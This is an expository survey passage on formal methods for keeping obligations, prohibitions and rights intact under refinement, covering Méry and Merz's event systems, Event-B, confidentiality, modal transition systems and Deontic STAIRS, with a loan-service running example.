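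They treat obligations as liveness properties, in a strict and a weak version. They first consider requiring the obligatory event immediately, before anything else happens, but that reading easily leads to contradictions. For example, a computer user with a duty to change a password has to log in first, and an immediate duty would forbid the login.

The two versions differ if the condition stops holding for some other reason. Suppose a client owes 300, clears the debt with an extra payment, and then never pays another instalment. This violates the strict obligation but satisfies the weak one. Méry and Merz find the weak version more reasonable in this case. The weak version also has the same form as a fairness condition, so a system satisfies it if the system uses the obligation's condition as the event's fairness condition.

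### Matching every detailed run with an abstract one

To refine an event system, the developer writes a second one with its own variables and a gluing invariant *J*, a formula that relates concrete states to the abstract states they represent. Besides checking that the new system is well formed, the developer proves four conditions:

1. For every initial state of the detailed system, there is an initial abstract state that *J* relates to it.
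2. If a detailed event refines an abstract event and happens in a state that *J* relates to an abstract one, then the abstract event can happen there too, and *J* relates the results.
3. If a detailed event is new, *J* relates the state after it to the same abstract state as before.
4. Whenever the fairness condition of an abstract event holds, then eventually either some event that refines it happens or the condition stops holding.

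The first three conditions amount to a forward simulation in which the abstract system may stay in the same state. If "an application is waiting" is the fairness condition for assessing an application, the fourth condition rules out the idle loan service, which leaves the application in Received forever.

Méry and Merz prove that, under these conditions, every run of the detailed system has a matching run of the abstract one, with *J* relating their states at every position. The proof constructs the abstract run one step at a time, starting from the state that condition 1 supplies. When the detailed system takes a step that refines an abstract event, condition 2 supplies the matching step. When it takes a new kind of step, such as writing to a log, the abstract run stays in the same state, which the definition of a run allows.

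Fairness takes more care because several abstract events may explain the same change of state, and the wrong choice of explanations could leave out an event that fairness requires. The proof therefore keeps every explanation of each step and chooses among them at the end. Since there are only countably many events, one can choose so that every event that fairness continues to require occurs infinitely often. Condition 4 ensures that there are enough steps to choose from.

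Refinement therefore preserves both prohibitions and obligations. For a prohibition, if the detailed bank grants a loan, condition 2 implies that the abstract event for new loans is feasible in the corresponding abstract state. The developer has already proved that this event is feasible only if the risk is not high, so the risk is not high. For an obligation, the matching abstract run satisfies the leads-to formula. The detailed run has corresponding states and events at the same positions, so it satisfies the corresponding formula.

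Merz's slides summarize this as "nothing to prove" for obligations and prohibitions. That is true only once the refinement itself is proved, and condition 4 requires a liveness proof about the detailed system. Much of the work on obligations moves into condition 4, but the developer does it only once for each fairness condition, and every obligation that relies on that fairness condition then carries over.

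The four conditions do not guarantee that rights survive refinement. Conditions 1 to 3 each require something the detailed system does to have an abstract counterpart. Only condition 4 works in the other direction, and it applies only to events with a fairness condition. Extra payments have no fairness condition, so a developer could delete them from the detailed bank and still prove all four conditions.

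### What the gluing invariant leaves to the developer

The theorem transfers properties "modulo the gluing invariant", which the developer chooses. Suppose the specification records each application's risk level, and the detailed service records a score from 0 to 100. The developer might let *J* relate scores of 80 and above to "high" and have the service approve only applications that score below 80. The proof succeeds, but it would also succeed with 95 in both places, because none of the four conditions determines what the lender meant by high risk.

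Obligations depend on *J* in the same way. Suppose the detailed service puts a decision letter in a queue and later posts it. If *J* relates "letter in the queue" to a decided application, the service counts as fulfilling its obligation to decide even if it never posts the letter. Someone who knows the purpose of the norm has to read *J* and judge whether it is right.

A vague *J* does no harm to this prohibition. If *J* relates a score of 85 to both "medium" and "high", condition 2 has to hold for both, and it fails for "high", so the developer cannot prove that a service approving at 85 is a refinement. But a vague *J* causes a different problem for temporal formulas, because Méry and Merz translate them in a way that can weaken them. "Whenever *A*, eventually *B*" becomes "whenever all the corresponding abstract states satisfy *A*, eventually some corresponding abstract state satisfies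 *B*", which makes the first half harder to trigger and the second half easier to satisfy. The weakening disappears if each concrete state represents exactly one abstract state, which is a good reason to write *J* that way.

### An extra payment that needs approval

Consider a client who owes 5,000, has a limit of 1,000 on extra payments, and has made none so far. In the abstract bank, the client can pay 700 extra at any time. Méry and Merz refine this single event into a procedure with three events:

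- *Demand:* the client asks to pay some amount extra. This is feasible for any existing loan, and the bank adds the demand to its open ones.
- *Approval:* the bank accepts an open demand that keeps the total within the limit, and the payment takes place.
- *Rejection:* the bank turns down an open demand that would exceed the limit.

Approval refines the abstract payment. The other two events are new and do not change the abstract variables. Approval and rejection each use their own guard as their fairness condition, so the bank cannot leave a demand open forever.

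This is a correct refinement, but it doesn't preserve the right as written. The client is within the limit and wants to pay 700 now, but the payment happens only through approval, which is not feasible until a demand is open. The refined bank can also no longer choose to accept 1,200, because it can approve only amounts within the limit. That breaks no norm, since nobody had a right to the larger payment.

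One remedy would be to require that some event refining the payment be immediately feasible whenever the abstract right holds. Méry and Merz reject this as too strong. It would exclude the demand procedure and many other refinements that split one abstract step into several, and such refinements account for most of the interesting differences between an abstract system and a detailed one.

They instead replace the abstract right with a right to start and an obligation to finish. Let *pay* be the abstract event, *start* the detailed event that opens the procedure, and *finish* the detailed event that refines *pay*. The developer has to prove

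right(*pay*) → right(*start*), and

*start* ⤳ (*finish* ∨ ¬right(*pay*)).

If a procedure has several starting and finishing events, one of each is enough. In the detailed system, *start* must also be feasible whenever the right to start holds.

In the bank example, *start* is the client's demand for an extra payment. The client may make this demand on any existing loan, so the first formula is true. For the second, suppose the client makes a single demand, for 700. The total of extra payments changes only when the bank approves one, so the demand stays within the limit and the bank cannot reject it. The fairness condition for approval then stays true until the bank approves the demand.

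The client's right has changed from "I can pay now" to "I can ask now, and the payment will happen if my right lasts". The new version has no deadline, so a bank that took ten years to approve would still satisfy it. Méry and Merz leave real-time deadlines out of their method, though they see no conceptual obstacle to adding them.

The same repair works at the next level. If a demand later becomes a form to fill in and submit, the developer proves a right to open the form and an obligation that ends in a demand. Another approach is to mark in the specification which transitions a refinement must keep and which it may drop, as modal transition systems do.

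### Two demands that exceed the limit together

Now suppose the same client demands 700, then another 600 before the bank replies. Each amount is within the limit of 1,000, but together they come to 1,300.

At first the bank can reject neither demand, because each one alone would keep the total within the limit. Fairness therefore requires it to approve one of them. If it approves the 700, adding the 600 would bring the total to 1,300, so the client's right to pay the 600 ends, along with the bank's obligation to approve it. Rejecting the 600 is now feasible, and fairness ensures that the bank does so. If the bank approves the 600 first, it rejects the 700.

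The client is therefore guaranteed that one of the two payments will go through, but not which one. In the abstract bank, the client could have chosen by paying the 700 first. By demanding both, the client lets the bank choose. After the rejection, the client can still spend the rest of the limit, which is 300 or 400.

A strict obligation would not work here, because it would require the bank to approve both demands and exceed the limit. In 2004, Merz gave a similar reason for the weak version, with the example of a client who applies for two loans at once but is not entitled to both.

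The finishing obligation also doesn't require a separate approval for each demand. Suppose the client demands 300 twice, which is affordable. A single approval of 300 after both demands satisfies the leads-to formula for each. In the earlier of the two papers by Méry and Merz, the bank stores open demands in a set, where two identical demands become one entry, so one approval clears both. The 2007 version stores them in a multiset, which keeps both entries, and fairness then produces two approvals. It also adds the fairness condition on rejections, without which a client who asked for too much could wait forever for a rejection.

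### Ending an obligation by ending its condition

The weak obligation lapses as soon as its condition becomes false, whatever the reason. With two demands, the client makes it false by using up the limit. But suppose the specification also has an event that lets the bank lower a client's limit. The client demands 700, the bank lowers the limit to 500, and then rejects the demand. This satisfies the finishing obligation, because the right to pay 700 no longer holds.

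Suppose that instead of lowering the limit permanently, the bank suspends all extra payments for an hour every night. The condition is then false once a day, so every demand is followed by a moment when the right does not hold. A system that never approves anything therefore still satisfies the weak obligation. A stronger form of fairness would rule out such a system by requiring any event that keeps becoming possible to happen eventually. Méry and Merz say they could extend their framework in this way with a fuller temporal logic.

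Refinement limits the damage, provided that each concrete state represents exactly one abstract state. New events then don't change the abstract variables, and refined events change them only as the specification allows, so a developer can't add a new way of ending the condition in a later step. In the bank example as Méry and Merz published it, no event changes a client's limit after the loan begins, so no refinement can use the trick of lowering the limit. The loan service has similar protection. If a detailed version deletes an undecided application, *J* must still relate the result to Received, because no other state in the specification fits what happened, and the application still counts as undecided.

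So the place to look for this weakness is the first specification. For each weak obligation, a reviewer can list the events that make its condition false and ask who controls them. If the party with the duty controls one of them, a more exact formula would specify the acceptable ways for the duty to end. For example, it could require a demand to lead either to approval or to a state in which the client's own payments have used up the limit. The general weak form cannot make this distinction because, unlike the agency-based logics of the last section, it does not record who made the condition false.

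### When fairness requires what a norm forbids

Another difficulty arises if a fairness condition requires an event that a prohibition rules out. Merz's slides refine granting a loan into an application by the client and an approval by an employee. Suppose the bank makes "the application is open" the fairness condition for approval, and then forbids approval at high risk. If a high-risk application is open and the client can't withdraw it, the fairness condition stays true forever but approval never becomes feasible, so no run can continue from there.

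The result is worse than a system that gets stuck. A run is defined as a sequence that satisfies all fairness conditions, so the only runs left are those in which no high-risk client ever applies. The developer can now prove that the bank approves every application and never approves one from a high-risk client. Both statements are true of every run, but only because the model excludes high-risk clients.

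Méry and Merz prevent this with two checks. In a well-formed system, an event must be feasible whenever its fairness condition holds. When a developer adds a prohibition on an event, the event's fairness condition must also imply that the prohibition does not apply. Merz's version of the example is consistent with this, because its obligation to approve covers only low and medium risk.

The check detects the conflict but does not determine which requirement should take priority. It also prevents the developer from adding some prohibitions at later stages. Suppose the specification guarantees, through fairness, that every medium-risk application is approved, and a rule added later forbids approval without proof of income. For an applicant who has none, the abstract fairness condition stays true but the detailed approval never happens, so condition 4 fails. The developer must then weaken the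 original guarantee or use a method such as Deontic STAIRS, in which the rules change along with the system. The developer can add a prohibition at any level if nothing requires the prohibited event.

### Liveness and availability in Event-B

Event-B has close counterparts of the first three conditions, but its standard rules do not include the fourth. *Foundations for using Linear Temporal Logic in Event-B refinement*, by Hoang, Schneider and colleagues, shows the effect with a lift. The abstract lift has two events, moving to the top and moving to the ground floor, and every trip up leads to a trip down. A refinement adds doors, which must be closed for the lift to move. The doors may now open and close for ever, or stay open for good, so the lift may never come down. Event-B still accepts the refinement.

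Hoang and colleagues then prove that temporal formulas do carry over, in translated form, under extra conditions. New events must not be able to run forever without an original event occurring, and the final system must never deadlock. If the formula contains a negation, each concrete state must also represent only one abstract state. Intermediate versions in the chain of refinements may violate the first two conditions, as long as the final version meets them.

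Their main example is a vending machine in five versions. The first has three states, and an automatic model checker easily confirms that every selection leads to a delivery. The last has unboundedly many states, which rules out checking it state by state. In two of the intermediate versions, a customer can keep inserting coins forever without selecting anything. The last version stops accepting payment once the customer's credit matches the stock, and the original result applies to it. The development required 99 proofs, 97 of which the tools found automatically.

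The bank's demand procedure would not meet these conditions, because a client can keep making demands forever. Méry and Merz allow this and rely on fairness to ensure that the bank still answers. The Event-B approach would need a cap on demands, but would not then need to assume that the bank schedules its events fairly.

Prohibitions survive refinement only if they concern events or variables that the specification contains. *Managing LTL properties in Event-B refinement* (2014) points out that "the doors never close" is true of the abstract lift, which has no doors, and false of the refinement. Similarly, "the service never sells applicants' data" is true of the six-state loan service because nothing in it represents a sale. A developer can add a sale as a new event that leaves the six states unchanged, and the refinement proof will succeed. A norm about something the first specification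 omits can be checked only at the level where that thing appears, so checking it earlier requires adding that thing to the first specification.

Event-B's closest equivalent to a right is a formula that says an event is enabled. Hoang and colleagues show that such formulas need a further condition to survive refinement. In one variant of the vending machine, a customer who has chosen a biscuit gets it only after choosing chocolate as well. This is a correct refinement, but it removes an option that the earlier machine offered. The added condition is that whenever the abstract event is enabled, either a refinement of it or some new event must be enabled in the final system.

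This repair guarantees that a customer who does nothing but wait will eventually have the option. The guarantee is weaker than Méry and Merz's in that it only makes an event available, whereas their repair makes the payment happen, but stronger in that the customer can still decide not to use the event.

Under the translated formula, the guarantee lapses if any other original event happens in the meantime, whoever causes it. In a machine that fetches an apple and then a pear, a customer who takes the apple early may never be offered a pear, which seems fair because the customer chose the apple. But in a bank built this way, an instalment collected by direct debit could end the guarantee while the client was still waiting.

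### Confidentiality

Computer security researchers met a similar problem before any of this work on rights. Unlike safety and liveness properties, requirements that outsiders learn no secrets generally do not survive refinement. *Preserving Information Flow Properties under Refinement* (Mantel, 2001) traces the problem to a 1989 discussion by Jacob.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a small example. A system holds a secret bit and may output 0, 1 or the secret. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies the policy that its possible outputs do not depend on the secret. A developer then removes the first two options, so that the system always outputs the secret. Every trace of the new system was a trace of the old one, but the new system violates the policy.

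The same thing can happen in the loan service without anyone intending it. Suppose the specification allows a reply at any time within thirty days, whatever the applicant's risk. A developer makes the service reply to low-risk applicants the next day and to high-risk applicants after three weeks, because high-risk applications need more checks. Every reply meets the deadline and breaks no norm on approvals, but a housemate who sees when the letter arrives can infer the applicant's risk.

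McLean explained the pattern in 1994 by treating such requirements as conditions on a whole set of traces. Typically, for every trace there must be another that looks the same to an outsider but contains different secrets. Refinement may remove that second trace, just as it may remove the continuation that a right requires. Prohibitions and obligations survive refinement because they apply to each trace separately. A complete list of traces is enough to check confidentiality of this kind but not rights, since the two loan services with identical traces differed in whether an applicant could get a review.

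Some confidentiality requirements do survive refinement. Clarkson and Schneider describe one that says any two runs that look the same to an outsider at the start must keep looking the same. Removing runs cannot break it, because it never requires another run to exist. But the original secret-bit system violates it, since two runs can look the same at the start and then output different bits. A lender who adopted this requirement would have to set the timing of replies in the specification, for example by sending every letter on the tenth day.

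Mantel's alternative is closer to the repair for rights, because it adds conditions to refinement instead of changing the requirement. When a developer chooses steps to disable, Mantel's refinement operators either disable further steps or keep some of the chosen ones enabled, so that the result still hides the secrets. He argues that without these operators, developers would have to prove confidentiality again after every refinement or postpone the proof until the design was finished. Twenty years later, Baumann, Dam and colleagues still wrote of a "troubled relationship" between refinement and information-flow security in *On Compositional Information Flow Aware Refinement* (2021). Méry and Merz do not address the problem, noting that access rules do not constrain what an authorized user does with the data.

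## Marking which behaviour must and which may remain

The repairs for rights in the last section add conditions to the proof of each refinement. Another approach is to mark, in the specification itself, which steps every implementation has to keep. *A modal process logic* (Larsen and Thomsen, 1988) introduced modal transition systems, which carry such marks. *20 Years of Modal and Mixed Specifications* (Antonik, Huth and colleagues, 2008) points out that ordinary transition systems cannot clearly distinguish behaviour that the specification's author insists on from behaviour that the author merely allows. In the original loan table, for example, the lender's choice between approving and refusing looks just like the applicant's choice whether to ask for a review.

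### May-transitions and must-transitions

A modal transition system has a set of states *P*, a set of actions *A*, and two sets of transitions labelled with actions. The may-transitions are the steps that an implementation can have. The must-transitions are the steps that it has to have. Every must-transition is also a may-transition, so the specification never requires a step that it rules out:

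→□ ⊆ →◇ ⊆ *P* × *A* × *P*,

where □ stands for "must" and ◇ for "may".

A developer refines such a system by removing may-transitions that are not must-transitions, or by turning them into must-transitions, as *On the specification of modal systems* (2024) describes. Developers also split states, so the exact definition uses a relation *R* between concrete and abstract states. *R* is a modal refinement if, whenever it relates a concrete state *p* to an abstract state *q*, two conditions hold for every action *a*:

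1. If *p* has a may-transition for *a* to *p′*, then *q* has a may-transition for *a* to some *q′* to which *R* relates *p′*.
2. If *q* has a must-transition for *a* to *q′*, then *p* has a must-transition for *a* to some *p′* that *R* relates to *q′*.

*R* must also relate the initial states. Condition 1 is a forward simulation on the allowed steps. Condition 2 is a simulation in the opposite direction, on the required steps only. Refinement is complete when every may-transition is also a must-transition, which makes the result an implementation, an ordinary transition system with no choices left for the developer.

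### The loan service refined twice

Adding action names and marks to the loan service's steps turns it into a modal transition system. Modal transition systems allow states without outgoing transitions, so this version omits the loops that kept an application in Approved or Refused for ever.

| State | Action | Next state | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | wait | Received | may |
| Received | rate low | LowRisk | must |
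| Received | rate high | HighRisk | must |
| LowRisk | approve | Approved | may |
| LowRisk | refuse | Refused | may |
| HighRisk | refuse | Refused | must |
| Refused | ask for review | Review | must |
| Review | rate low | LowRisk | must |
| Review | rate high | HighRisk | must |

In the first refinement, the developer adds an income threshold, which splits LowRisk into two states, one for applicants whose income is sufficient and one for the rest. The first has only a must-transition for *approve*, and the second has only a must-transition for *refuse*. Each *rate low* transition becomes two must-transitions, one to each new state. *R* relates both new states to LowRisk and every other state to the state with the same name.

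Both conditions hold. LowRisk allows *approve* and *refuse*, so condition 1 permits either. LowRisk requires neither, so condition 2 lets the developer drop one in each new state. This threshold would have failed the enabledness condition from the first section.

In the second refinement, the developer removes the optional step *wait*, so the service rates each application in its first step. Every remaining transition is now a must-transition, and the service is an implementation. The action *ask for review* is still available in Refused.

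Suppose the developer instead tries to save money by denying reviews to applicants with insufficient income. Refusing these applicants now leads to a separate final state with no outgoing transitions. *R* has to relate this state to Refused, because a refusal in the specification leads only there. But Refused has a must-transition for *ask for review* and the final state has no matching transition, so condition 2 fails, even though the service would pass a check for trace inclusion.

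The developer cannot add *approve* to HighRisk either, because condition 1 fails when the specification has no such may-transition. Omitting a may-transition from the specification therefore prohibits it.

### True, false and unknown

Before refinement is complete, some questions about the service have no answer. For example, whether it ever makes applicants wait depends on whether the developer keeps *wait*. Logicians give the corresponding formulas a third truth value, "unknown".

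The simplest formulas use two operators. The formula ⟨*a*⟩ φ means that some transition for *a* leads to a state where φ is true, and [*a*] φ means that every transition for *a* leads to such a state.

| Formula | True if | False if |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨*a*⟩ φ | some must-transition for *a* leads to a state where φ is true | every may-transition for *a* leads to a state where φ is false |
| [*a*] φ | every may-transition for *a* leads to a state where φ is true | some must-transition for *a* leads to a state where φ is false |

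In all other cases the formula is unknown. Negation swaps true and false and leaves unknown unchanged. The formula ⟨*a*⟩ ⊤ means that *a* is available.

| Formula | Specification | With the income threshold | Without waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| At HighRisk: ⟨approve⟩ ⊤ | False | False | False |
| At Refused: ⟨ask for review⟩ ⊤ | True | True | True |
| At LowRisk: ⟨approve⟩ ⊤ | Unknown | True if income is sufficient, otherwise false | True if income is sufficient, otherwise false |
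| At Received: ⟨wait⟩ ⊤ | Unknown | Unknown | False |

Modal refinement preserves true and false answers, so only unknown answers can change. Suppose ⟨*a*⟩ φ is true at an abstract state because a must-transition leads to a state where φ is true. By condition 2, every concrete state related to the abstract state has a matching must-transition, and the same argument then applies to φ in the next state. If [*a*] φ is true at the abstract state, φ is true after every *a*-transition allowed there. By condition 1, every *a*-transition from a related concrete state matches one of these, so the same argument applies to φ again. The argument for false formulas is similar.

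The same idea extends to temporal formulas. May-transitions over-approximate what an implementation can do, and must-transitions under-approximate it. *Abstract Family-based Model Checking using Modal Featured Transition Systems* (2018) uses both to preserve formulas of CTL\*, a logic that includes LTL and CTL, across families of related products. In the loan service, ∀G (Refused → ⟨ask for review⟩ ⊤) is true of the specification because every reachable Refused state has a must-transition for asking for review. The applicant's right to ask for review therefore holds in every implementation, although it is a branching property.

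"Unknown" sometimes reflects a limit of the method rather than a choice the specification leaves open. The formula "waiting is available or waiting is not available" is true of every implementation, but the rules make it unknown because both halves are unknown in the specification. Generalized model checking is more exact. It checks whether any implementation satisfies a given formula, so it can show that all implementations satisfy a formula by showing that none satisfies its negation. Antonik and colleagues report that for CTL this takes time exponential in the length of the formula in the worst case.

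### Who has to do what

"May" can be read as permission in the weak sense, since a may-transition is a step that nothing forbids. "Must" cannot be read as obligation if an obligation is a duty to act, because the applicant has a must-transition for *ask for review* but no duty to ask. Marking a transition as "must" does not make the service take it either. If the developer keeps *wait* as a must-transition, the service still has a run in which an application waits for ever, although both ratings are available at every moment. The obligation to decide still needs a fairness condition or a deadline.

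A must-transition is an option that every implementation has to offer, which is what a right requires. *Labelled transition systems as a Stone space* calls it a "contractual guarantee". Whoever builds the system has a duty to provide the option for the benefit of whoever can take the step, but the marks do not record who benefits. For example, the must-transition for *refuse* in HighRisk keeps the service from getting stuck, but it does not mean that high-risk applicants have a right to a refusal.

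Research on product families shows how easily the two readings get mixed up. A product family is a set of similar products, such as coffee machines for different markets, with some features in common and others optional. In *Deontic Logics for Modeling Behavioural Variability*, Asirelli, ter Beek and colleagues translated a simple kind of modal transition system into a deontic formula meant to be true of exactly the products in the family. They defined an action as obligatory if it is the only permitted action.

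In their coffee machine, a customer who has inserted a coin chooses between sugar and no sugar, and every machine has to offer both buttons. The formula for that state makes both *sugar* and *no sugar* obligatory. Under their definition this is a contradiction, because each obligation rules out the other action. The formula makes sense only if "obligatory" means that the machine has to offer the action.

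Asirelli, ter Beek and colleagues (2010) adopted that meaning in *A deontic logical framework for modelling product families*. In their new logic, DHML, O(*a*) is true in a state if *a* is permitted there and the state has a must-transition for *a*. One of their formulas is true if every path of the machine eventually reaches a state where O(*coffee*) is true. It stays true even if a customer always buys cappuccino, because the machine still offers coffee each time. They also note that ordinary temporal logic uses one notion of possibility for both what a customer can do with a machine and what a manufacturer can include in it, so they use deontic operators to separate the two.

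DHML can also state conditions that link one optional feature to another, which the marks alone cannot. In the coffee example, a machine that serves cappuccino has to ring a tone, and a machine that takes dollars must not serve cappuccino. Lending law contains similar conditions, such as the European rule that ties the right to human intervention to automated processing. If *rate automatically* is an optional action, a lender could write a version of this rule for refused applicants as

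∃F ⟨rate automatically⟩ ⊤ → ∀G (Refused → O(ask for review)).

A must-transition for *ask for review* would impose the duty on every service in the family, including those where people make all the assessments, while a may-transition would impose it on none.

### Requiring at least one of several steps

The loan specification makes both *approve* and *refuse* optional in LowRisk, so a developer can remove both and leave low-risk applicants without a decision. Marking both as must-transitions would prevent this, but it would also prevent the developer from setting a credit rule.

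Beneš and Křetínský, in *Process Algebra for Modal Transition Systemses*, describe the same gap in a server that can answer a request directly or query a database. Their transition systems with obligations replace the must-transitions with a formula for each state, built from transitions with "and" and "or". LowRisk gets the obligation

(approve, Approved) ∨ (refuse, Refused),

and Refused gets the single transition to Review. To check a refinement, one considers every set of transitions that satisfies the concrete state's obligation. Each such set has to include matches for some set that satisfies the abstract state's obligation. The state for sufficient income passes, because its obligation requires *approve*. A state that requires nothing fails, because the empty set satisfies its obligation but matches neither *approve* nor *refuse*.

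These obligations can express more than marks can. If a marked specification allows one implementation that only approves in LowRisk and another that only refuses, it cannot require either step, so it also allows a service that does neither. Beneš and Křetínský prove that mixed transition systems, which drop the rule that every must-transition is also a may-transition, have the same limitation.

"Obligation" here still means a duty to offer something. It prevents the service from getting stuck in LowRisk, so a decision follows there if the service never stops while a step is available. But it would not rule out an endless loop like *wait* in Received. Temporal formulas are also easy to misjudge on marked specifications. In the original table without *wait*, every complete path through the may-transitions reaches a decision, yet an implementation can drop both decisions and get stuck. Beneš,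 Černá and Křetínský (2011) found an error in an earlier method for checking LTL formulas on such systems and gave corrected algorithms in *Modal transition systems*.

Neither marks nor obligations make a developer choose consistently. A developer could split LowRisk by whether the case has been through a review, then apply the income threshold before a review and always refuse after one. The result is a correct modal refinement in which every refused applicant can still ask for a review, but the review can never lead to a loan.

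Parametric modal transition systems address this with parameters whose values stay fixed throughout an implementation. Křetínský (2017), in *30 years of modal transition systems*, gives the example of a traffic light that may or may not show yellow between green and red. Without a parameter, an implementation could show yellow one time and skip it the next. If the loan specification had a separate state for each income bracket, and one parameter for each state to fix the decision there, the service would have to treat an applicant in a given bracket the same way before and after a review. Another parameter could make the right to a review depend on whether the service uses automated rating.

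### Sound but incomplete

Ideally, a check would compare the specifications' implementations directly. A specification *S* thoroughly refines *T* if every implementation of *S* is also an implementation of *T*. Modal refinement implies thorough refinement, because one can chain the relation from an implementation to *S* with the relation from *S* to *T*. The converse fails, and a small example based on one in Křetínský's survey shows why.

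In specification *S*, an optional refusal leads to a single state where *ask for review* is optional. In specification *T*, an optional refusal can lead to either of two states, one where *ask for review* is required and one with no transitions. The two specifications have the same implementations, because in any finished service each refused state either offers a review or doesn't. But *S* does not modally refine *T*, because the refused state in *S* matches neither refused state in *T*. It does not require *ask for review*, as the first does, and it allows *ask for review*, which the second does not.

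A check can therefore fail even when every implementation satisfies the specification. This cannot happen if the abstract specification is deterministic, meaning that no state has two may-transitions for the same action, because the two kinds of refinement then coincide. The loan table is deterministic, so if a later version fails the check against it, some implementation of that version violates the table. The version with the income threshold is not deterministic, because *rate low* leads to two states. If a second refinement fails against that version, the developer should also check the refinement against the original table.

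Checking modal refinement takes much less computation. An algorithm can start with every pair of a concrete and an abstract state, delete the pairs that violate either condition, and repeat until nothing changes. The first loan refinement has 7 × 6 = 42 pairs. Each round but the last deletes at least one pair, so the running time is polynomial in the sizes of the two systems. Beneš and colleagues show that refinement is no harder to check when specifications can require at least one of several steps.

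In 2008, Antonik and colleagues showed that thorough refinement can be decided in exponential time and is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Křetínský later reported that it is also EXPTIME-hard, which makes it EXPTIME-complete. *On Refinements of Boolean and Parametric Modal Transition Systems* (2013) gives a practical way to compute modal refinement for systems with parameters and uses it to approximate thorough refinement.

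Modal refinement also requires mandatory actions to be available immediately. Suppose a refused applicant has to open a form before asking for a review. *Ask for review* is no longer available in Refused, so condition 2 fails, and *open form* matches nothing in the specification, so condition 1 fails too. Méry and Merz rejected a similar requirement of immediate availability as too strong. Weaker versions of modal refinement ignore internal steps, but the applicant opens the form, so the developer would have to treat that step as internal or put it in the specification from the start.

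Marks also let several people specify one system. A regulator could write a specification that allows everything and requires only that *ask for review* be available after every refusal, while the lender specifies the rest. The two specifications are compatible if they have a common implementation. Antonik and colleagues prove that deciding whether one exists for a finite set of modal specifications is PSPACE-hard and takes at most exponential time. An auditor could use the same test to look for flaws, by specifying a service that must offer *rate high* followed by *approve* and may do anything else. This specification has no common implementation with the loan table, so no implementation of the table can grant a loan straight after a high rating.

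## Refining the rules and the system together

Most of the methods so far add detail to the system while the norms stay the same, but in real projects the norms often change too. A lender might start with a ban on high-risk loans and decide halfway through development to ban medium-risk loans as well. The developer then needs to know which earlier results still hold and what has to change in the service.

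In *Compositional Refinement of Policies in UML*, Solhaug and Stølen introduced Deontic STAIRS, a language for sets of norms that become more detailed step by step. It extends UML sequence diagrams, which show the messages that pass between the parts of a system. Their later work allows the system to be refined at the same time as the rules.

### Rules with a trigger and a body

A rule in Deontic STAIRS has three parts. The trigger is the behaviour that makes the rule apply, the body is the behaviour the rule governs, and the modality makes the body obligatory, forbidden or permitted. In one of Solhaug and Stølen's examples, the trigger is a third failed login in a row, and the application must then disable the user, log the incident and alert the user. A rule without a trigger always applies.

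A permission in Deontic STAIRS requires the system to offer the behaviour in the body, so it is a right and not just the absence of a prohibition. The lender could write four rules:

| Rule | Trigger | Body |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | apply | approve at high risk |
| Obligation | apply | any approval, or refuse |
| Right to a review | refuse | ask for review |
| Right to a second chance | ask for review | approve at low or medium risk |

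The last rule is new. It addresses a gap from the previous section, where a developer could keep the review but make sure it never led to a loan.

A trace fulfils a trigger or a body if it contains its messages in order, even with other messages in between. The table therefore attaches the risk level to the approval. If the rule instead forbade *approve* after *rate high*, it would also forbid a loan to someone after a review had lowered their rating, because the high rating would still come before the approval in the trace.

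Solhaug and Stølen, in *Preservation of Policy Adherence under Refinement*, combine all the rules into one requirement. For each trace *h*, the norm set determines a triple (*a*, *u*, *C*):

- *a* is the set of acceptable traces, which fulfil every obligation that *h* triggers.
- *u* is the set of unacceptable traces, which do what some prohibition triggered by *h* forbids.
- *C* contains one set of traces for each right that *h* triggers. The system has to offer behaviour from each of these sets.

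For the trace *apply, refuse*, *a* contains the traces in which a decision follows *apply*, and *u* contains those in which *approve at high risk* follows *apply*. *C* has one member, the set of traces in which *ask for review* follows *refuse*. For the trace *apply, approve at low risk*, *C* is empty because *refuse* does not occur. If a trace triggers no rules, every trace is acceptable and none is unacceptable.

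### Alternatives that have to stay

Runde and colleagues separated underspecification from inherent nondeterminism in STAIRS, the design method on which the language builds. A STAIRS specification is a set of alternatives, and the system has to keep all of them. Each alternative is a pair (*p*, *n*), where *p* contains the valid traces, or ways to carry it out, and *n* the invalid ones. The alternative allows the traces in *p* \ *n*, those in *p* but not in *n*. If it allows several, the developer may choose among them.

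A small specification of the loan service, *S*₁, has four alternatives.

| Alternative | Traces it allows |
|---|---|
| Loan | apply, approve at low risk |
| | apply, approve at medium risk |
| Refusal | apply, refuse |
| Refusal after review | apply, refuse, ask for review, refuse |
| Loan after review | apply, refuse, ask for review, approve at medium risk |

The credit rule leaves the developer a choice only in the first alternative, where the developer can lend at both risk levels or at just one. In this design, a review can lower a high rating to medium but no further.

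A specification adheres to a norm set if every trace *h* that any of its alternatives allows meets three conditions, with (*a*, *u*, *C*) determined by *h*:

1. *h* is in *a*.
2. *h* is not in *u*.
3. For every set *H* in *C*, there is an alternative whose allowed traces are all in *H*.

Condition 3 requires all the traces of one alternative to be in *H* because the developer may later keep any one of those traces. *S*₁ adheres to the four rules. Each of its traces contains a decision after *apply*, and none contains an approval at high risk. Both alternatives with a review honour the right to a review, and "Loan after review" honours the right to a second chance.

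In STAIRS refinement, each alternative in the detailed specification takes its traces from some alternative in the abstract one, and each abstract alternative has a detailed counterpart that takes its traces from it. These two requirements resemble those that may-transitions and must-transitions place on refinement. If the norm set stays fixed, the detailed specification adheres to it whenever the abstract one does. Every detailed trace is also an abstract trace, so it meets the first two conditions. The third also holds, because if all the traces of an abstract alternative are in *H*, so are those of its detailed counterpart. This kind of refinement therefore preserves rights, whereas Méry and Merz found that standard refinement of event systems does not guarantee them.

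These rights are weaker than the branching formula for the loan service. Suppose some refusals are automatic and others come from an employee, and only applicants refused by an employee can ask for a review. Condition 3 still holds, because it requires one alternative with a review somewhere in the specification but does not connect it to the refused applicant. Solhaug and Stølen's earlier definition, for finished systems, is stricter. Each trace that triggers a right must share a beginning, up to and including the trigger, with a trace that fulfils the right. An automatic refusal would fail this test. But the earlier definition still treats a system as a set of traces, so it cannot distinguish the two loan services in the first section that had identical traces but different rights.

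### Tightening the norm set

The result for a fixed norm set is enough if the lender settles every rule before development begins. Solhaug (2009), in *Policy Specification Using Sequence Diagrams Applied to Trust Management*, calls this separate development. In combined development, the rules and the system both change, so the rules need their own refinement relation.

Let *P*₁ and *P*₂ be norm sets that assign (*a*₁, *u*₁, *C*₁) and (*a*₂, *u*₂, *C*₂) to a trace. *P*₂ refines *P*₁ if, for every trace:

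- *a*₂ ⊆ *a*₁, so the obligations are at least as demanding as before;
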